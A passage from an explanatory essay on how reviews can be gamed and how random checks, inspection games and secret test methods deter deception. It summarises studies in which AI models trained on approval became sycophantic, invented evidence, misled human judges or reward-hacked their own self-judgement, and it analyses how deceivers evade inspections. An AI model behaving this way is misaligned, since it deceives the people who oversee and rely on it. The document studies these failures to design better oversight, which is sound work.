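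### How much quality a high score implies

The regressional variant can be put into numbers. Let *V* be the true quality of a file and *G* the adviser's skill at passing, and let the review score be *S* = *V* + *G*. Suppose *V* and *G* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so that an average file scores zero. The expected quality of a file with score *s* is then

E[*V* | *S* = *s*] = *s* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*G*)).

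The variance, var, measures how much a quantity varies from file to file, so the fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. If var(*V*) and var(*G*) are both 1, a file that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.0. If advisers differ more in their skill at passing, so that var(*G*) is 4, a file with the same score has an expected quality of 0.4.

Under this formula, a higher score still predicts better advice, but the expected difference in quality is smaller than the difference in scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. The discount can change which file the minister should prefer. Suppose passing skill has a variance of 4 among long-serving advisers, some of whom have studied the review closely, and a variance of 1 among newcomers. A long-serving adviser's file that scores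 2 then has an expected quality of 0.4, while a newcomer's file that scores 1.5 has an expected quality of 0.75. If long-serving advisers are also better at passing on average, the minister should discount their scores further.

The formula assumes a normal distribution, under which extreme values are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error in a measure produces extreme values much more often than the goal does, the highest scores can go with worse results. Suppose *V* and *G* each have variance 1, but one file in a hundred also uses a format that reviewers overrate by 10 points. A file that scores 4 almost certainly doesn't use the format, so its expected quality is 2.0. A file that scores 9 almost certainly does, and would have scored −1 without the extra 10 points, so its expected quality is −0.5. A minister who always took the top-scoring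 file would do worse than one who took a file with a moderately high score.

### Promoting the advisers who pass

Suppose the ministry promotes the top-scoring 10% of its advisers. If quality and passing skill both have a variance of 1, the promoted advisers score 2.48 on average, of which 1.24 is quality. If the variance of passing skill is 4, their average score rises to 3.92, but only 0.78 of that is quality.

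A longer record reduces only the part of the error that comes from luck. Suppose luck, which changes with every file, accounts for 3 of the error variance of 4, and the adviser's lasting skill at passing accounts for the other 1. An average score of 2 over ten files then implies an expected quality of 0.87, up from 0.4 for a single file. With that same average, expected quality can't rise above 1.0 however many files the ministry reviews, because the adviser brings the same skill to all of them.

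Promotion can also make deceivers more common among senior advisers than among juniors. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of advisers were deceivers, and 95 per cent of prepared deceivers passed each review, against 90 per cent of honest advisers. If the ministry promotes only people who have passed ten reviews in a row, about 16 per cent of those promoted will be deceivers, assuming that an honest mistake in one file doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in the next.

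### Letting advisers revise until they pass

Most reviews allow an adviser to correct a file and submit it again. If a wrong recommendation has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, its chance of passing at least once is 67 per cent in five attempts and 89 per cent in ten. The adviser may sincerely believe the recommendation and take each rejection to mean that the file needs to be clearer.

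Revision tends to favour passing skill over quality because drafts of the same recommendation differ mainly in presentation. Suppose that among ten drafts of a file, the variance of quality is 0.1 and the variance of passing skill is 1. The best-scoring draft would score about 1.6 points above the average, but only about 0.15 points of that would come from better advice. An adviser who tests drafts on a language model can make this selection in an afternoon, before the ministry's reviewers see anything.

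In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied the same kind of selection in AI models. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Developers often score a model's answers with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

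They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy became more common on questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and less common on the others. Choosing the best of many drafts therefore produces more of whatever the reviewer already rewards, including truthfulness. In the ministry, it would do the most damage on subjects where reviewers share a misconception.

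### Training an AI adviser on reviewers' verdicts

Training can apply the same selection to an AI adviser, even if nobody wants the model to mislead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's judgements of a model's answers and then adjusts the model to produce answers that people would judge better.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes errors more convincing. They used two small models, both now old. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. The rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human judgement, with two different reward models for the story questions and two simple tests for each program. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes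 to judge each program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs often passed every test the students devised. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

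*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, raises serious doubts about the experiment. It reports that the reward models never saw the stories. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to find the answer. Because the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, it learned to make its answers sound correct.

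They repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer went up at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two set-ups. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so missing text can't fully explain the original result.

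*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a response from Wen and colleagues. They argue that people with limited time can't check long documents either, so a reward model that isn't given the story is a realistic stand-in for them. That describes many reviews fairly, but it isn't a reason to expect the same result from every kind of RLHF. For a ministry, the dispute suggests that it matters a great deal whether reviewers can see the underlying record, because without it they can reward only the adviser's argument.

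Later experiments are less open to this objection. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), models acted as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and earned its reward almost entirely by making an AI juror more confident of guilt. When the juror started out doubtful, the models invented about one claim per case at the start of training and more than six by the end.

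One of the models invented facts more often against the doubtful juror than against a neutral one. A reviewer who is hard to persuade but doesn't check claims against the record may therefore encourage fabrication. Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish sound arguments from invented facts.

Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether their invented claims were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that they were false. Some of the fabrications were therefore errors, and a reviewer who looked only for signs of a hidden aim would miss them. The jurors were AI models, so the results don't show how many of the invented claims would have fooled people.

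The judge can also be a copy of the adviser. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on its verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. When three judges from different model families had to agree, they still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. In tests on programming and competition mathematics, picking the best of several drafts had the same effect without any training.

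Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length. When the model could reason, about 84 per cent of its answers were correct before training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only about 9 points. The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so this kind of training is most dangerous on questions the adviser usually gets wrong.

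Adding a deception detector to training may not fix this. *AI Deception* warns that pressure against deception can also produce more covert forms of it.

### When preparing for review improves the advice

Preparing for a review can also improve advice. If an adviser gets the migration costs right because reviewers will check them, the minister benefits, whatever the adviser's motive. Similarly, in Chandna and colleagues' rerun, training an AI model for approval made it much more accurate once it could read the stories.

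The improvement may not last. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems using a weaker model's verdicts. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below the weaker model's, which was about 67 per cent, and rose to 72.6 per cent. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, so someone who could see only the reward would not have known when to stop training.

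Kenton and colleagues got better results by also training the model to play a critic, which tried to persuade the judge that an answer was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and held up for much longer. Training the model on the correct answers gave a peak of 77.3 per cent. But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at length, so they had to limit its word count. A ministry that rewarded its red team for every file it got rejected might face the same problem.

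A small amount of reliable information may be enough to keep training on course. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar rise and collapse in accuracy. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse.

If a share *u* of files are unsound, and an unsound file passes with probability *f*, then unsound advice passes and reaches the minister at the rate *u* × *f*. Preparation helps the minister only if it reduces *u* by a larger factor than it raises *f*.

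Suppose 40 of every 100 files are unsound and a quarter of those pass, so 10 unsound files reach the minister. If preparation doubles the chance that an unsound file passes, it must also halve the number of unsound files to keep the number reaching the minister at 10. If it repairs only 10 of the 40, 15 unsound files get through. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the share of wrong outputs hardly fell, though it would have had to fall by about a third or more to offset the rise in mistaken approval.

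The minister may accept a few more unsound files if many more sound ones also pass. But the pass rate rises whether the extra files that pass are sound or unsound, so the ministry needs a separate measure of quality, such as whether suppliers it approved two years ago delivered on time. Zhou's study used a similar measure, an answer key that the judge never saw and that wasn't used in training. If the pass rate rises and the separate measure doesn't, advisers are only getting better at passing. The ministry also has to keep this measure out of its promotion decisions, or advisers will aim at it too.

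Even a favourable result applies only to the average adviser. A strategic deceiver who tailors a file to the review will fix every fault except the one their hidden aim depends on. The ministry's advice could therefore improve overall while the recommendation of B stayed as misleading as before.

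## Choosing questions and reviewers at random

An adviser who fixes every fault except the useful one can be sure of passing only by knowing where the reviewers will look. If the ministry draws its questions or reviewers by lot for each file, the adviser has to guess, even knowing all the rules of the draw. In the earlier example of the twenty places, reviewers who examined twelve drawn at random would catch a deceiver 60 per cent of the time, as often as they catch an honest error.

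### Why a predictable choice fails

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources decides what to check, and somebody else decides whether to break a rule. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir's *Inspection games* (2002) traces the field to arms-control problems of the 1960s and lists later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

Suppose the reviewers have time to examine only one topic in depth, the costs or the timetable. If they always choose the costs, the adviser distorts the timetable. If they realise this and switch to the timetable, the adviser should distort the costs instead. The reviewers do best to choose at random, so that the adviser can't predict which topic they will check.

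*Mixed and Continuous Strategies* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives a tax example. Preventing or catching a cheat is worth 4 to the tax authority, and an audit costs it *C*. Obeying the law costs a taxpayer 1, and a cheat who is audited pays a fine of *F*. If the two sides choose at the same time, the authority audits with probability 1/*F* and taxpayers cheat with probability *C*/4. With *C* = 1 and *F* = 5, the authority audits 20 per cent of the time and taxpayers cheat 25 per cent of the time.

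Some cheating persists because the tax authority audits only when it expects to find something. It does better if it announces that it will audit a random fifth of all returns and then does so, even though it expects everyone to be honest. Taxpayers no longer gain by cheating, and the authority's payoff rises from 3 to 3.8.

A ministry may find it harder to keep such a promise than to run the draw. When checks deter deception, they find very little of it, and somebody looking for savings will ask why reviewers spend weeks on honest files. If the ministry then cuts the checks, deception becomes worthwhile again.

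### How often reviewers have to check

Let *G* be what a deceiver gains if the reviewers miss the deception, and *L* what the deceiver loses if they catch it, both compared with giving honest advice. Let *p* be the chance that they check the relevant part of the file, and *d* the chance that a check exposes the deception. The deceiver's expected gain is

(1 − *pd*)*G* − *pdL*,

which is zero or less when

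*pd* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Rasmusen's audit rate follows from this condition. Compared with obeying, a taxpayer who cheats gains 1 if not audited and loses 4 if audited. Audits always detect cheating, so *p* must be at least 1/5.

Suppose a deceiver in the ministry would gain 10 if undetected and lose 40 if caught. To deter it, the reviewers need at least a 20 per cent chance of catching the deception. If a check catches deception 80 per cent of the time, they have to run it at least 25 per cent of the time.

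Random selection changes only *p*, the chance that a file is checked. If the adviser misleads with true statements, and a check exposes this only 15 per cent of the time, the reviewers cannot reach a 20 per cent chance of exposing it even by checking every file. Choosing questions at random therefore helps little if the same rehearsed answer satisfies all of them.

False accusations also weaken the deterrent, because they make honesty less attractive. If 10 per cent of checks on honest advisers end in a false accusation, and a falsely accused adviser also loses 40, the reviewers have to check about 28 per cent of the time instead of 25.

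### Too few checks to go round

If reviewers can make only a few checks, spreading them at random may deter nobody. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) explains this with police on a road. When there are few police and their positions are secret, the risk of being caught on any one mile is so low that drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce their positions, drivers at least slow down there. With enough police, secrecy works better because the risk is high enough to stop speeding on the whole road.

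Lazear also considers announcing a stretch of road and patrolling it at random. For the July 4 weekend of 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

Suppose a file has ten topics, each with its own gain of 10 and loss of 40, so each needs a 25 per cent chance of being checked. The table shows how many topics the reviewers can protect.

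| Checks per file | Drawn from all ten topics | Exact topics announced | Drawn from an announced shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

If reviewers check one topic drawn at random from all ten, each topic has a 10 per cent chance of being checked, which is too low to deter deception. Drawing from a shortlist of four raises the chance for each of those topics to the 25 per cent needed for deterrence. If reviewers can check three of the ten topics, each has a 30 per cent chance, so they no longer need a shortlist.

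Preventing deception and catching it can require different policies. Lazear notes that a tax authority with few auditors deters more fraud by announcing what it will audit, but collects more money by keeping its targets secret and fining the people it catches. If the ministry judges its red team by how many deceptions the team uncovers, the team has a similar reason to prefer a random draw that does not deter deception.

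Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, reach a related result about people. In their example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random from all 100 citizens, all 50 willing offenders commit crimes. If they announce that they will check all 50 brown-eyed citizens and nobody else, only the 25 willing offenders with blue eyes commit crimes, even though eye colour is unrelated to crime.

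They tested their theory on speed checks in the Belgian province of East Flanders between 2000 and 2003, where the police announced some of the locations in advance. The records covered 6.5 million cars and supported several of the theory's predictions.

But Eeckhout and colleagues assume that people cannot easily move between the two groups. Citizens can't change their eye colour, but an adviser who needs only one distortion can move it from a topic on the shortlist to one that isn't. A shortlist of four topics would work if a different person wrote each part of the file, or if the other six topics could not change the decision. Otherwise a strategic deceiver would use one of those six, and the ministry would have to find time for three checks.

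Topics also differ in how much a deceiver could gain from them. Suppose two topics offer a gain of 40 and the other eight a gain of 5, with a possible loss of 40 on every topic. The reviewers have to check each of the first two 62.5 per cent of the time and each of the others about 14 per cent of the time. Drawing three topics with equal probability would leave the two important ones open to deception, but a weighted draw could protect all ten with an average of 2.4 checks.

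### Making rewards uncertain

Random checks may also encourage advisers to work on everything that might count. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which parts the examiners would test. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) examine when the benefits of this kind of uncertainty outweigh its drawbacks.

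In their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks and finds one of them easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer wants a balance. With measured performance *x*₁ and *x*₂, a coin toss decides whether the employee's pay is

α + β*x*₁ + *k*β*x*₂ or α + β*x*₂ + *k*β*x*₁.

Here α is fixed pay, β is the rate for the task that counts more, and *k*, which is less than 1, sets how much the other task counts. The employee knows both formulas but has to do the work before learning which one applies.

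Suppose an adviser has ten days to spend on the costs and the timetable. A day on the costs earns 1 point and a day on the timetable earns 0.8. If both count equally, the adviser does best to spend all ten days on the costs. If a coin toss decides that only one will count, spending all ten days on the costs earns either 10 points or nothing. Spending about 4.4 days on the costs and 5.6 on the timetable earns about 4.4 points either way. That is slightly less than the gamble's average of 5 points, but a cautious adviser would accept it to avoid the risk of earning nothing.

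People who dislike risk want compensation for bearing this uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues show that for any random scheme of this kind, some predictable scheme produces the same total effort with less risk. A predictable scheme is therefore better for the employer if it knows which task the employee finds easier, if the employee doesn't much mind risk, or if a balance between the tasks isn't valuable enough. Randomness can do better when the employee only slightly prefers one task, or when the employee is very cautious and the employer can measure performance accurately.

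Uncertain rewards are therefore better at preventing neglect than at preventing deception. They could persuade a cautious official to stop skimping on the timetable, but an adviser who badly wants B to win may be willing to gamble. Meanwhile, the honest advisers bear the extra risk on every file.

### What a single random check can reveal

A principal can also use random checks to learn about things that nobody checked. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019), a firm wants to know the sum of a programmer's skills in mathematics and coding but can test only one of them. It asks the programmer what share of the total comes from mathematics, then gives the mathematics test with a probability equal to the reported share.

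Suppose a candidate's true scores are 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding. An honest candidate reports that mathematics makes up 75 per cent of the total. Whichever subject the firm then tests, it can work out the other score and the correct total of 0.8.

If the candidate claims to be equally good at mathematics and coding, the firm is equally likely to give either test. After the mathematics test, the firm believes that both scores are 0.6, for a total of 1.2. After the coding test, it believes that both are 0.2, for a total of 0.4. The average total is still 0.8, so the candidate gains nothing by lying.

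The method fails if each skill makes the other more valuable. Suppose the firm cares about the product of the two scores. The truth is then worth 0.12 to the candidate, while the same lie is worth 0.36 or 0.04 with equal probability, an average of 0.20. Carroll and Egorov prove that in such cases no scheme with one check can always reveal the whole truth. A payments system that has to be both fast and reliable is probably such a case.

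An adviser who only wants the minister to say yes presents a different problem, because a better impression helps only if it changes the decision. According to Carroll and Egorov, Glazer and Rubinstein studied such yes-or-no decisions in a 2004 paper, again allowing the listener one check. The listener tries to make as few mistakes as possible, and may have to choose the check at random to do so.

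However, randomness isn't always the best remedy for a predictable test. *Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) gives the example of European banks that report one safety ratio every month and another every quarter. Some banks temporarily reduced their liquid assets before the end of the quarter to improve the second ratio, then rebuilt them.

Giving two tests in a random order makes such adjustments harder, but it also makes it harder for qualified candidates to pass. Qiu and Shan prove that a fixed order with suitably strict tests does at least as well if the tester's first priority is to pass no unqualified candidates. Their result concerns the order of tests that every candidate has to take. A ministry with time for all its questions could therefore keep the order fixed and raise its standards, but one with time for only a few still has to choose which to ask.

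### How a pool of questions wears out

Suppose the ministry writes 40 questions and draws 8 for each review. A given question has an 80 per cent chance of not coming up in any one round, so the expected share that an adviser has seen after *r* rounds is

1 − 0.8^*r*.

On average, an adviser has met about 67 per cent of the questions in the pool after five reviews and 89 per cent after ten. The sixth review contains on average 2.6 questions that the adviser hasn't met, and the eleventh fewer than one. Advisers who tell each other what they were asked learn the pool much faster. Ten colleagues who have each had one review, with questions drawn separately for each, together know as much as one adviser who has had ten.

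Knowing the questions helps a deceiver most when a prepared speech can satisfy them or when the pool has gaps. If the 40 questions cover only 17 of the 20 places where a fault could be, no draw will test the other three, and an experienced adviser can work out which they are. Hiding the pool would slow the adviser down but would not fill the gaps.

The ministry can also replace questions after using them. If it retires all 8 after every round, an adviser never gets the same question twice, but somebody has to write 8 good new ones each time. If it replaces 4 of the 8, the share that a regular adviser knows rises towards 50 per cent and stays there. Rewording an old question doesn't replace it, because the same prepared answer still works.

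Drawing questions at random also makes reviews less comparable. One adviser may fail on a hard set and another pass on an easy one, which is unfair and makes pass rates harder to interpret. The ministry could ask everyone a few of the same questions and draw the rest at random, as long as it assumes advisers know the shared ones in advance.

### Drawing the reviewers

A regular adviser learns each reviewer's strengths and weaknesses. Choosing the reviewer at random prevents the adviser from tailoring a file to one person. The next table gives invented probabilities that each of two reviewers would find a fault.

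| Place of the fault | First reviewer | Second reviewer | One drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Timetable | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Staffing | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the adviser could distort only the costs or the timetable, choosing the reviewer at random would raise the risk of being caught from 10 per cent to 50. But neither reviewer is good at finding faults in the staffing plan, so an adviser who can distort that plan faces a risk of only 5 per cent, even with a random choice. Reviewers who took the same training course may well share such a weakness.

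Choosing at random among copies of one AI model would add even less. Using models from different families should help, though Zhou's three-family panel suggests this variety isn't enough by itself.

The ministry should draw the reviewer's name after the adviser has submitted the file, so that the adviser cannot tailor it to the reviewer or lobby them beforehand. This goes further than the rotation Ellerman recommends, because under rotation an adviser may know who holds the post this year.

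The draw should also include only people who understand the subject. In the example where reviewers had to check 25 per cent of the time, each check had an 80 per cent chance of finding the deception. If less expert reviewers have only a 50 per cent chance, they have to check 40 per cent of the time to deter it equally well.

Reviewers may also be lazy, or on the adviser's side. Rasmusen describes a remedy in which two auditors report separately on the same matter, and the employer rewards them if they agree and punishes them if they don't. Each then has a reason to tell the truth if they expect the other to. They could also agree on a false report, but that is harder if the ministry draws their names separately and keeps them apart. The scheme suits matters with a definite answer, such as whether a trial finished on schedule. On matters of judgement, it would punish the independent disagreement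 a red team is supposed to provide.

### Where random checks stop deterring

The deterrence condition can be impossible to meet when a single deception is valuable enough. If the payments contract would bring a deceiver 360, and the possible loss is still 40, the reviewers need a 90 per cent chance of catching the deception to deter it. Their checks work only 80 per cent of the time, so they can't reach 90 per cent even if they always check the contract. With these figures, they can't deter any deception worth more than 160.

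The reviewers can still catch such a deception before the minister signs. They would catch it 80 per cent of the time if they always checked, but only 20 per cent of the time if a random draw gave each decision a 25 per cent chance of being checked, so the largest decisions should always get a full review. The minister could also reduce the gain from deception by approving B for a few banks first and deciding about the rest later.

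An adviser with little to lose is also hard to deter. If the gain is 10 and the loss falls from 40 to 5, the reviewers have to check about 83 per cent of the time instead of 25. A consultant on a last contract or an official about to retire might be in this position. The loss is hard to estimate for an AI adviser, because the threat of withdrawing the system deters it only if its aim depends on staying in use.

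Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study this problem with a home exam in which students report their own scores. The teacher can retest some of them in class but must never mark an honest student below their true score. The heaviest punishment for a lie is a grade of −ξ. Under the best schemes, the teacher retests a student who reports a score of *t* with probability

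(*t* − γ)/(*t* + ξ),

where γ is a minimum grade that students can have without any test. If γ is zero, this is the same as the deterrence condition, with a gain of *t* and a loss of ξ. If the teacher also can't punish a liar beyond giving them zero, ξ is zero too, and the teacher has to retest everyone who reports a score above zero.

A guaranteed grade gives students something to lose. If γ is 0.5 and ξ is still zero, the teacher has to retest only 37.5 per cent of those who report 0.8, but students who deserve less than 0.5 get a higher grade than they should. A ministry could similarly pay honest advisers enough that they would regret losing the job, but it would then have to pay mediocre ones that much too.

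Advisers can also exploit a fixed number of checks. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer series of occasions, and the other side can count the inspections. Even if the inspector commits to deciding at random each time whether to inspect, the other side obeys the rules only until the inspections run out.

Suppose the ministry has exactly two checks for an adviser's next ten files, a check never fails, and the adviser wants to deceive once, gaining 10 if it succeeds and losing 40 if it is caught. By von Stengel's formula, the checks run out before the last file about 36 per cent of the time, which leaves the adviser at least one safe file. If the ministry instead gives every file its own 20 per cent chance of a check, it still makes two checks on average, but no file is safe. The ministry would then need staff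 for more than two checks about a third of the time.

People are poor at choosing at random. They tend to avoid repeats when they choose in their heads, whereas a random draw of 8 questions from 40 would include at least one of the previous 8 about 86 per cent of the time. If a reviewer avoids repeats, an adviser who has just been reviewed knows 8 questions that won't come up next time, and can put a distortion where only those questions would expose it. Managers can also make a random draw predictable by drawing again whenever the result looks pointless or would trouble a trusted colleague.

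Von Stengel suggests that the inspector use a "roulette wheel" or some other device whose odds others can verify. The ministry could run such a draw after the adviser submits the file, record the result and forbid a second draw. Reviewers could still add questions about anything that worried them, as long as they also asked every question the draw selected.

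## Keeping the review method secret

A ministry that draws its questions by lot can publish or hide the rules of the draw. Even if it publishes them, an adviser won't know which questions will be drawn. Reviewers can decide separately whether to publish their method, the questions they draw and the standard for passing. The table shows how this applies to the payments case and to the US Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate how large banks would cope with a severe recession.

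| What reviewers can hide | In the payments case | In the Federal Reserve's tests before 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The method | How reviewers rebuild the migration costs | The models that project each bank's losses, which were mostly secret |
| The particular questions | The eight questions drawn for this file | The imaginary recession for that year, which banks saw before the test |
| The standard for passing | How far the adviser's figure may fall below the reviewers' own | The rule that turns losses into a capital requirement, which was public |

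Hiding the standard can restrain a deceiver. Suppose the reviewers make their own estimate of the migration costs and accept any figure up to 10 per cent below it. A deceptive adviser who knows this and can predict their estimate will understate the costs by 10 per cent and always pass. Suppose instead that the reviewers draw the margin at random between 0 and 20 per cent for each file and keep it secret. If the adviser gains 1 for each percentage point of understatement when the figure passes, and loses 10 if caught, the adviser does best to understate by 5 per cent, and fails a quarter of the time.

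The distortion is half as large, but an honest adviser whose estimate is 5 per cent too low now fails a quarter of the time. Under the published margin, that adviser would always have passed.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long faced a similar choice. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key has to stay secret, and it should be short and easy to change. An army has to teach its cipher to many people, some of whom the enemy will capture, and replacing the whole system is slow. Publishing the design also lets outsiders attack it and report weaknesses before anyone relies on it.

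In a review, the random draw of questions can serve as the key. The ministry can publish its method and draw new questions after the adviser submits each file, so it loses little if someone later reveals those questions. Following Kerckhoffs, it should check whether the review would still work against a deceiver who knows everything except the draw.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because an attacker normally needs the whole key to read a message, while a deceiver needs to know very little about the draw. There are nearly 77 million ways to draw 8 questions from 40, but if only one of the 40 would expose the fault, the deceiver has an 80 per cent chance of not being asked it.

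A review can also have gaps that no random draw of questions would cover. Cryptographers reject a cipher if they find a practical attack that works whatever the key is. A ministry may have to use a review with an equivalent flaw, because nobody knows how to write a question that reliably exposes a slanted judgement. Hiding the method then offers real protection, at least until a deceiver discovers the gap. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the ministry can add such secrecy but shouldn't depend on it.

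Another difference is that honest advisers have to get past the reviewers too, and secrecy makes it harder for them to prepare.

### How secrecy affects honest advisers

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) studies this problem in banking. In the model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate from its own model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits only if that asset is good enough. The safe asset always passes the test. The risky one passes if the regulator's estimate is above a threshold. Otherwise, the bank must give it up and bear a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

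Let *u* be the bank's gain from a risky asset that passes, *c* its cost if the asset fails, and *p* the chance of passing. The bank takes the risky asset if *pu* is at least (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

*p* ≥ *c*/(*u* + *c*).

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows whether an asset will pass and takes every risky asset that will, including those it knows to be bad. Leitner and Williams call this gaming. If the estimate is secret, the bank expects a bad asset to fail and doesn't take it. But it may also avoid a good asset for fear that the regulator will misjudge it.

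An invented example shows both effects. A bank can make 100 strong loans, 100 sound ones and 100 weak ones. A strong loan is worth 6 to society, a sound loan 4 and a weak loan −6. The bank gains 10 from each loan that passes and loses 15 from each that fails. Under a secret test, it therefore makes a loan only if the loan has at least a 60 per cent chance of passing.

| Test | Strong loans that pass | Sound loans that pass | Weak loans that pass | Benefit to society if revealed | Benefit to society if secret |
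|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80% | 50% | 20% | 560 | 480 |
| Easier | 95% | 75% | 45% | 600 | 870 |

When the hard test is secret, the bank makes only strong loans, and society loses so many sound loans that revealing the test would be better, even though the bank would game it. The bank also makes the sound loans if the secret test is the easier one, and it still avoids the weak loans. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator who can set the threshold freely always does better with a secret test than with a fully revealed one.

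An honest adviser may think B is the better supplier but know that reviewers may distrust its unfamiliar technology. Recommending the established supplier, A, is safe. If the adviser faces the same gains and losses as the bank, they will recommend B only if the recommendation has at least a 60 per cent chance of passing. A severe and secret review will therefore tend to produce recommendations that are hard to criticise, and the minister won't see the better ones that advisers were afraid to make.

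The ministry could respond by making the review easier to pass, or by making failure less damaging, for example by returning a rejected file without recording it against the adviser. If the adviser's loss falls from 15 to 5, a 33 per cent chance of passing is enough. This leniency also makes deception less risky, so it suits a ministry whose honest advisers are too timid.

#### Revealing part of the test

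If the regulator has to keep the hard test, it can help a cautious bank by revealing some of the failures in advance. Suppose it identifies the loans that would fail even the easier test. Each remaining sound loan then has a two-thirds chance of passing, so the bank makes those loans too, and the benefit to society rises from 480 to 680. The ministry could similarly publish a list of faults that always lead to rejection, such as a missing contingency plan. An honest adviser who avoided them all would have less to fear from the rest of the review.

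A reckless bank needs different information. Suppose a bank loses only 5 from a failed loan. Under the secret easier test, it makes weak loans as well, and the benefit to society is only 600, compared with 680 under the secret hard test. The regulator can do better by using the easier test and revealing which loans would pass even the hard one. The bank then makes the 20 weak loans that receive this assurance but avoids the other 80, because each now has only a 31 per cent chance of passing. The benefit rises to 750. According to Leitner and Williams, partial disclosure combined with a hard test is best when the bank has a strong appetite for risk.

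An honest adviser who heard early that the reviewers accepted the strongest parts of a file could spend the remaining time on the others. A deceiver could use the same message to learn where the reviewers had missed a distortion.

Disclosure can also be fairer when the people under review have very different amounts to lose. Suppose the regulator must use the same test for the reckless bank and for a cautious one that won't lend without a 98 per cent chance of passing. Whichever test it keeps secret, the cautious bank makes no loans, and the total benefit is at most 680. Revealing the easier test gives 600 from each bank, or 1,200 in all. Leitner and Williams show that full transparency is better than secrecy if the banks are different enough and face the same threshold. In a ministry, a secret review may frighten a junior official on probation but hardly worry a well-connected consultant.

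They suggest that their theory also applies to an investor who must approve a financial adviser's recommendation, and whose position is close to the minister's. But secrecy helps in their model because bad assets fail more often than good ones. If a deceiver can make a bad recommendation look as sound as a good one, a secret review will discourage good and bad recommendations equally.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

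The Federal Reserve has moved from partial secrecy towards full disclosure of the models it uses to stress-test large banks. It began the tests in 2009, and since 2020 the results have helped to determine how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. For years it described the models only in broad terms. In 2019 it began to publish more about certain equations and key variables, and to show how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still didn't reveal the models in full.

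The Federal Reserve also tried to be fair about what it kept secret in its stress tests. Under a policy in the Federal Register (2019), it would tell a bank nothing about the test that it didn't also tell the public, so a bank facing its first test would have the same official information as one that had taken part from the start.

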